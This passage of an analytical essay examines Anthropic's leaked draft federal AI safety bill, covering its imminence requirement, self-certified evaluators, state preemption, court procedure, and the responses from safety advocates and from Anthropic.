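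The larger change was the draft's use of the word "imminent". The framework let the agency act on a significant risk of catastrophe, and required imminence only for emergency measures taken before a court had ruled. Under the draft, the government could not block anything unless the danger was imminent.

Suppose an evaluator finds that the leading lab's new model would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Nobody knows of a biologist who is trying to make one. Under the framework, the finding is itself a violation, and the agency can seek restrictions on the model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent. The judge might agree, but the company's lawyers would have a good argument that no disaster was imminent.

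Even a successful case would bring only a suspension of 45 days at first.

### What safety advocates objected to

The backlash was quick, and some came from people who would normally be Anthropic's allies. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company "found itself on the defensive". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

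The fullest case against Anthropic's draft bill was Hashim's (2026) Transformer article, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for them and let them certify themselves.

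Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned of this in June, calling it "evaluator shopping". The draft let the labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators could still write favourable reports in the hope of being hired again.

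Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that found an imminent danger, but a lenient evaluator would be unlikely to find such a danger.

Hashim and Calvin also objected to the instructions for the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market. A law that lists only the harms from an order encourages judges to give those harms more attention, although a judge could hardly ignore the harm from the model, since the government's whole case would be about it.

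The most serious accusation was that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) gave this as the advocates' main complaint in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The accusation is half right. The bill would have given federal officials a new legal way to stop a model, but it was also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, so the bill would mostly have blocked laws that states might pass later. Hashim thought stronger state laws were on the way.

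The draft would also have been difficult to improve. It would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would have needed another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law which overrides state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Amodei had opened his June essay by complaining that Congress takes years to act, which is very hard to reconcile with a bill that leaves every future change to Congress.

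Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act. He praised the security rules for AI companies and the provisions on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Mark Neely, an Australian business consultant, also gave Anthropic some credit. He argued in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that a test a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. But he added that companies that write their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

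### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply at length and argued with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices. He said it did not include everything the company would eventually like to see in law.

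On preemption, Cimino said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. That may be true, but it is an argument for accepting preemption late in a negotiation, and Anthropic had included it in its opening offer.

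The revision would not settle the matter either, because a bill with self-certified evaluators and an imminence requirement fails Anthropic's own test for preemption, no matter how narrowly the clause is worded.

Cimino was less willing to concede on blocking. He thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to such a substantial power, though he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He drew a comparison with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that this comparison supports the critics, because American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer first. He likewise wanted AI models taken down before the argument began, because some AI disasters could be permanent.

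Mowshowitz is right about the comparison, but as he partly acknowledges, officials could abuse the power he proposes, or just threaten to use it. After June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about that.

On the numbers, Cimino said it was probably time to look again at the thresholds borrowed from California.

Amodei gave a rather different account on 7 December. He said his team had turned the framework into legislative text because some congressional offices had asked for it, and that the company had made mistakes in the process, as EconoTimes reported the next day in *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He did not consider the text a formal bill. He said the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself.

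The head of a company this size could plausibly not have read a 37-page draft, though that is more surprising for one who had spent the year calling for this law. A team exceeding its instructions might explain why there was a whole bill where a few paragraphs would do, but it doesn't answer the main question of why the bill was softer than the framework it was supposed to translate. The company's spokesperson had also said in October that Congress should act on these policies. If Amodei now thinks otherwise, somebody at Anthropic was asking Congress for things its chief executive did not want.

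### Do weaker rules support the charge?

These proposals count against the version of the charge that Sacks, Miller and others made popular, in which Anthropic wants rules so demanding that only giants can meet them. Self-certified evaluators competing on price would be cheap even for a firm just above the threshold for regulation. The government could rarely use its blocking power, so that power would seldom keep a rival off the market, and it would restrict open-weight developers less than the framework did.

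But an industry can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. The draft would have given the leading companies a federal law to point to, evaluators they chose themselves, and relief from state safety laws that were likely to get tougher. OpenAI and Google would have gained about as much as Anthropic. On this reading, the public would have lost out by getting less protection than the law appeared to offer.

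Mowshowitz thinks, in a third explanation that Hashim quotes with approval, that Anthropic was more afraid the government might enforce rules against Anthropic than that it couldn't enforce them against everyone. The draft's blocking provisions do read like a reply to the 12 June directive, because officials would need evidence, a judge and a renewal after 45 days.

If that was the purpose, the draft would not have achieved it. Cimino said the new power would leave the government's export controls and other national security authorities in place, and Lutnick had used export controls in June. An official who wanted to stop a model quickly could avoid the slower court procedure by sending another export-control letter.

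Fear of the Trump administration also explains only part of the draft. It accounts for the judge and the high standard of proof, but not for letting evaluators certify themselves or for taking powers away from California and New York, which had done nothing to Anthropic comparable to the June directive. Those two provisions would have saved the company trouble and money, and they most deserve suspicion.
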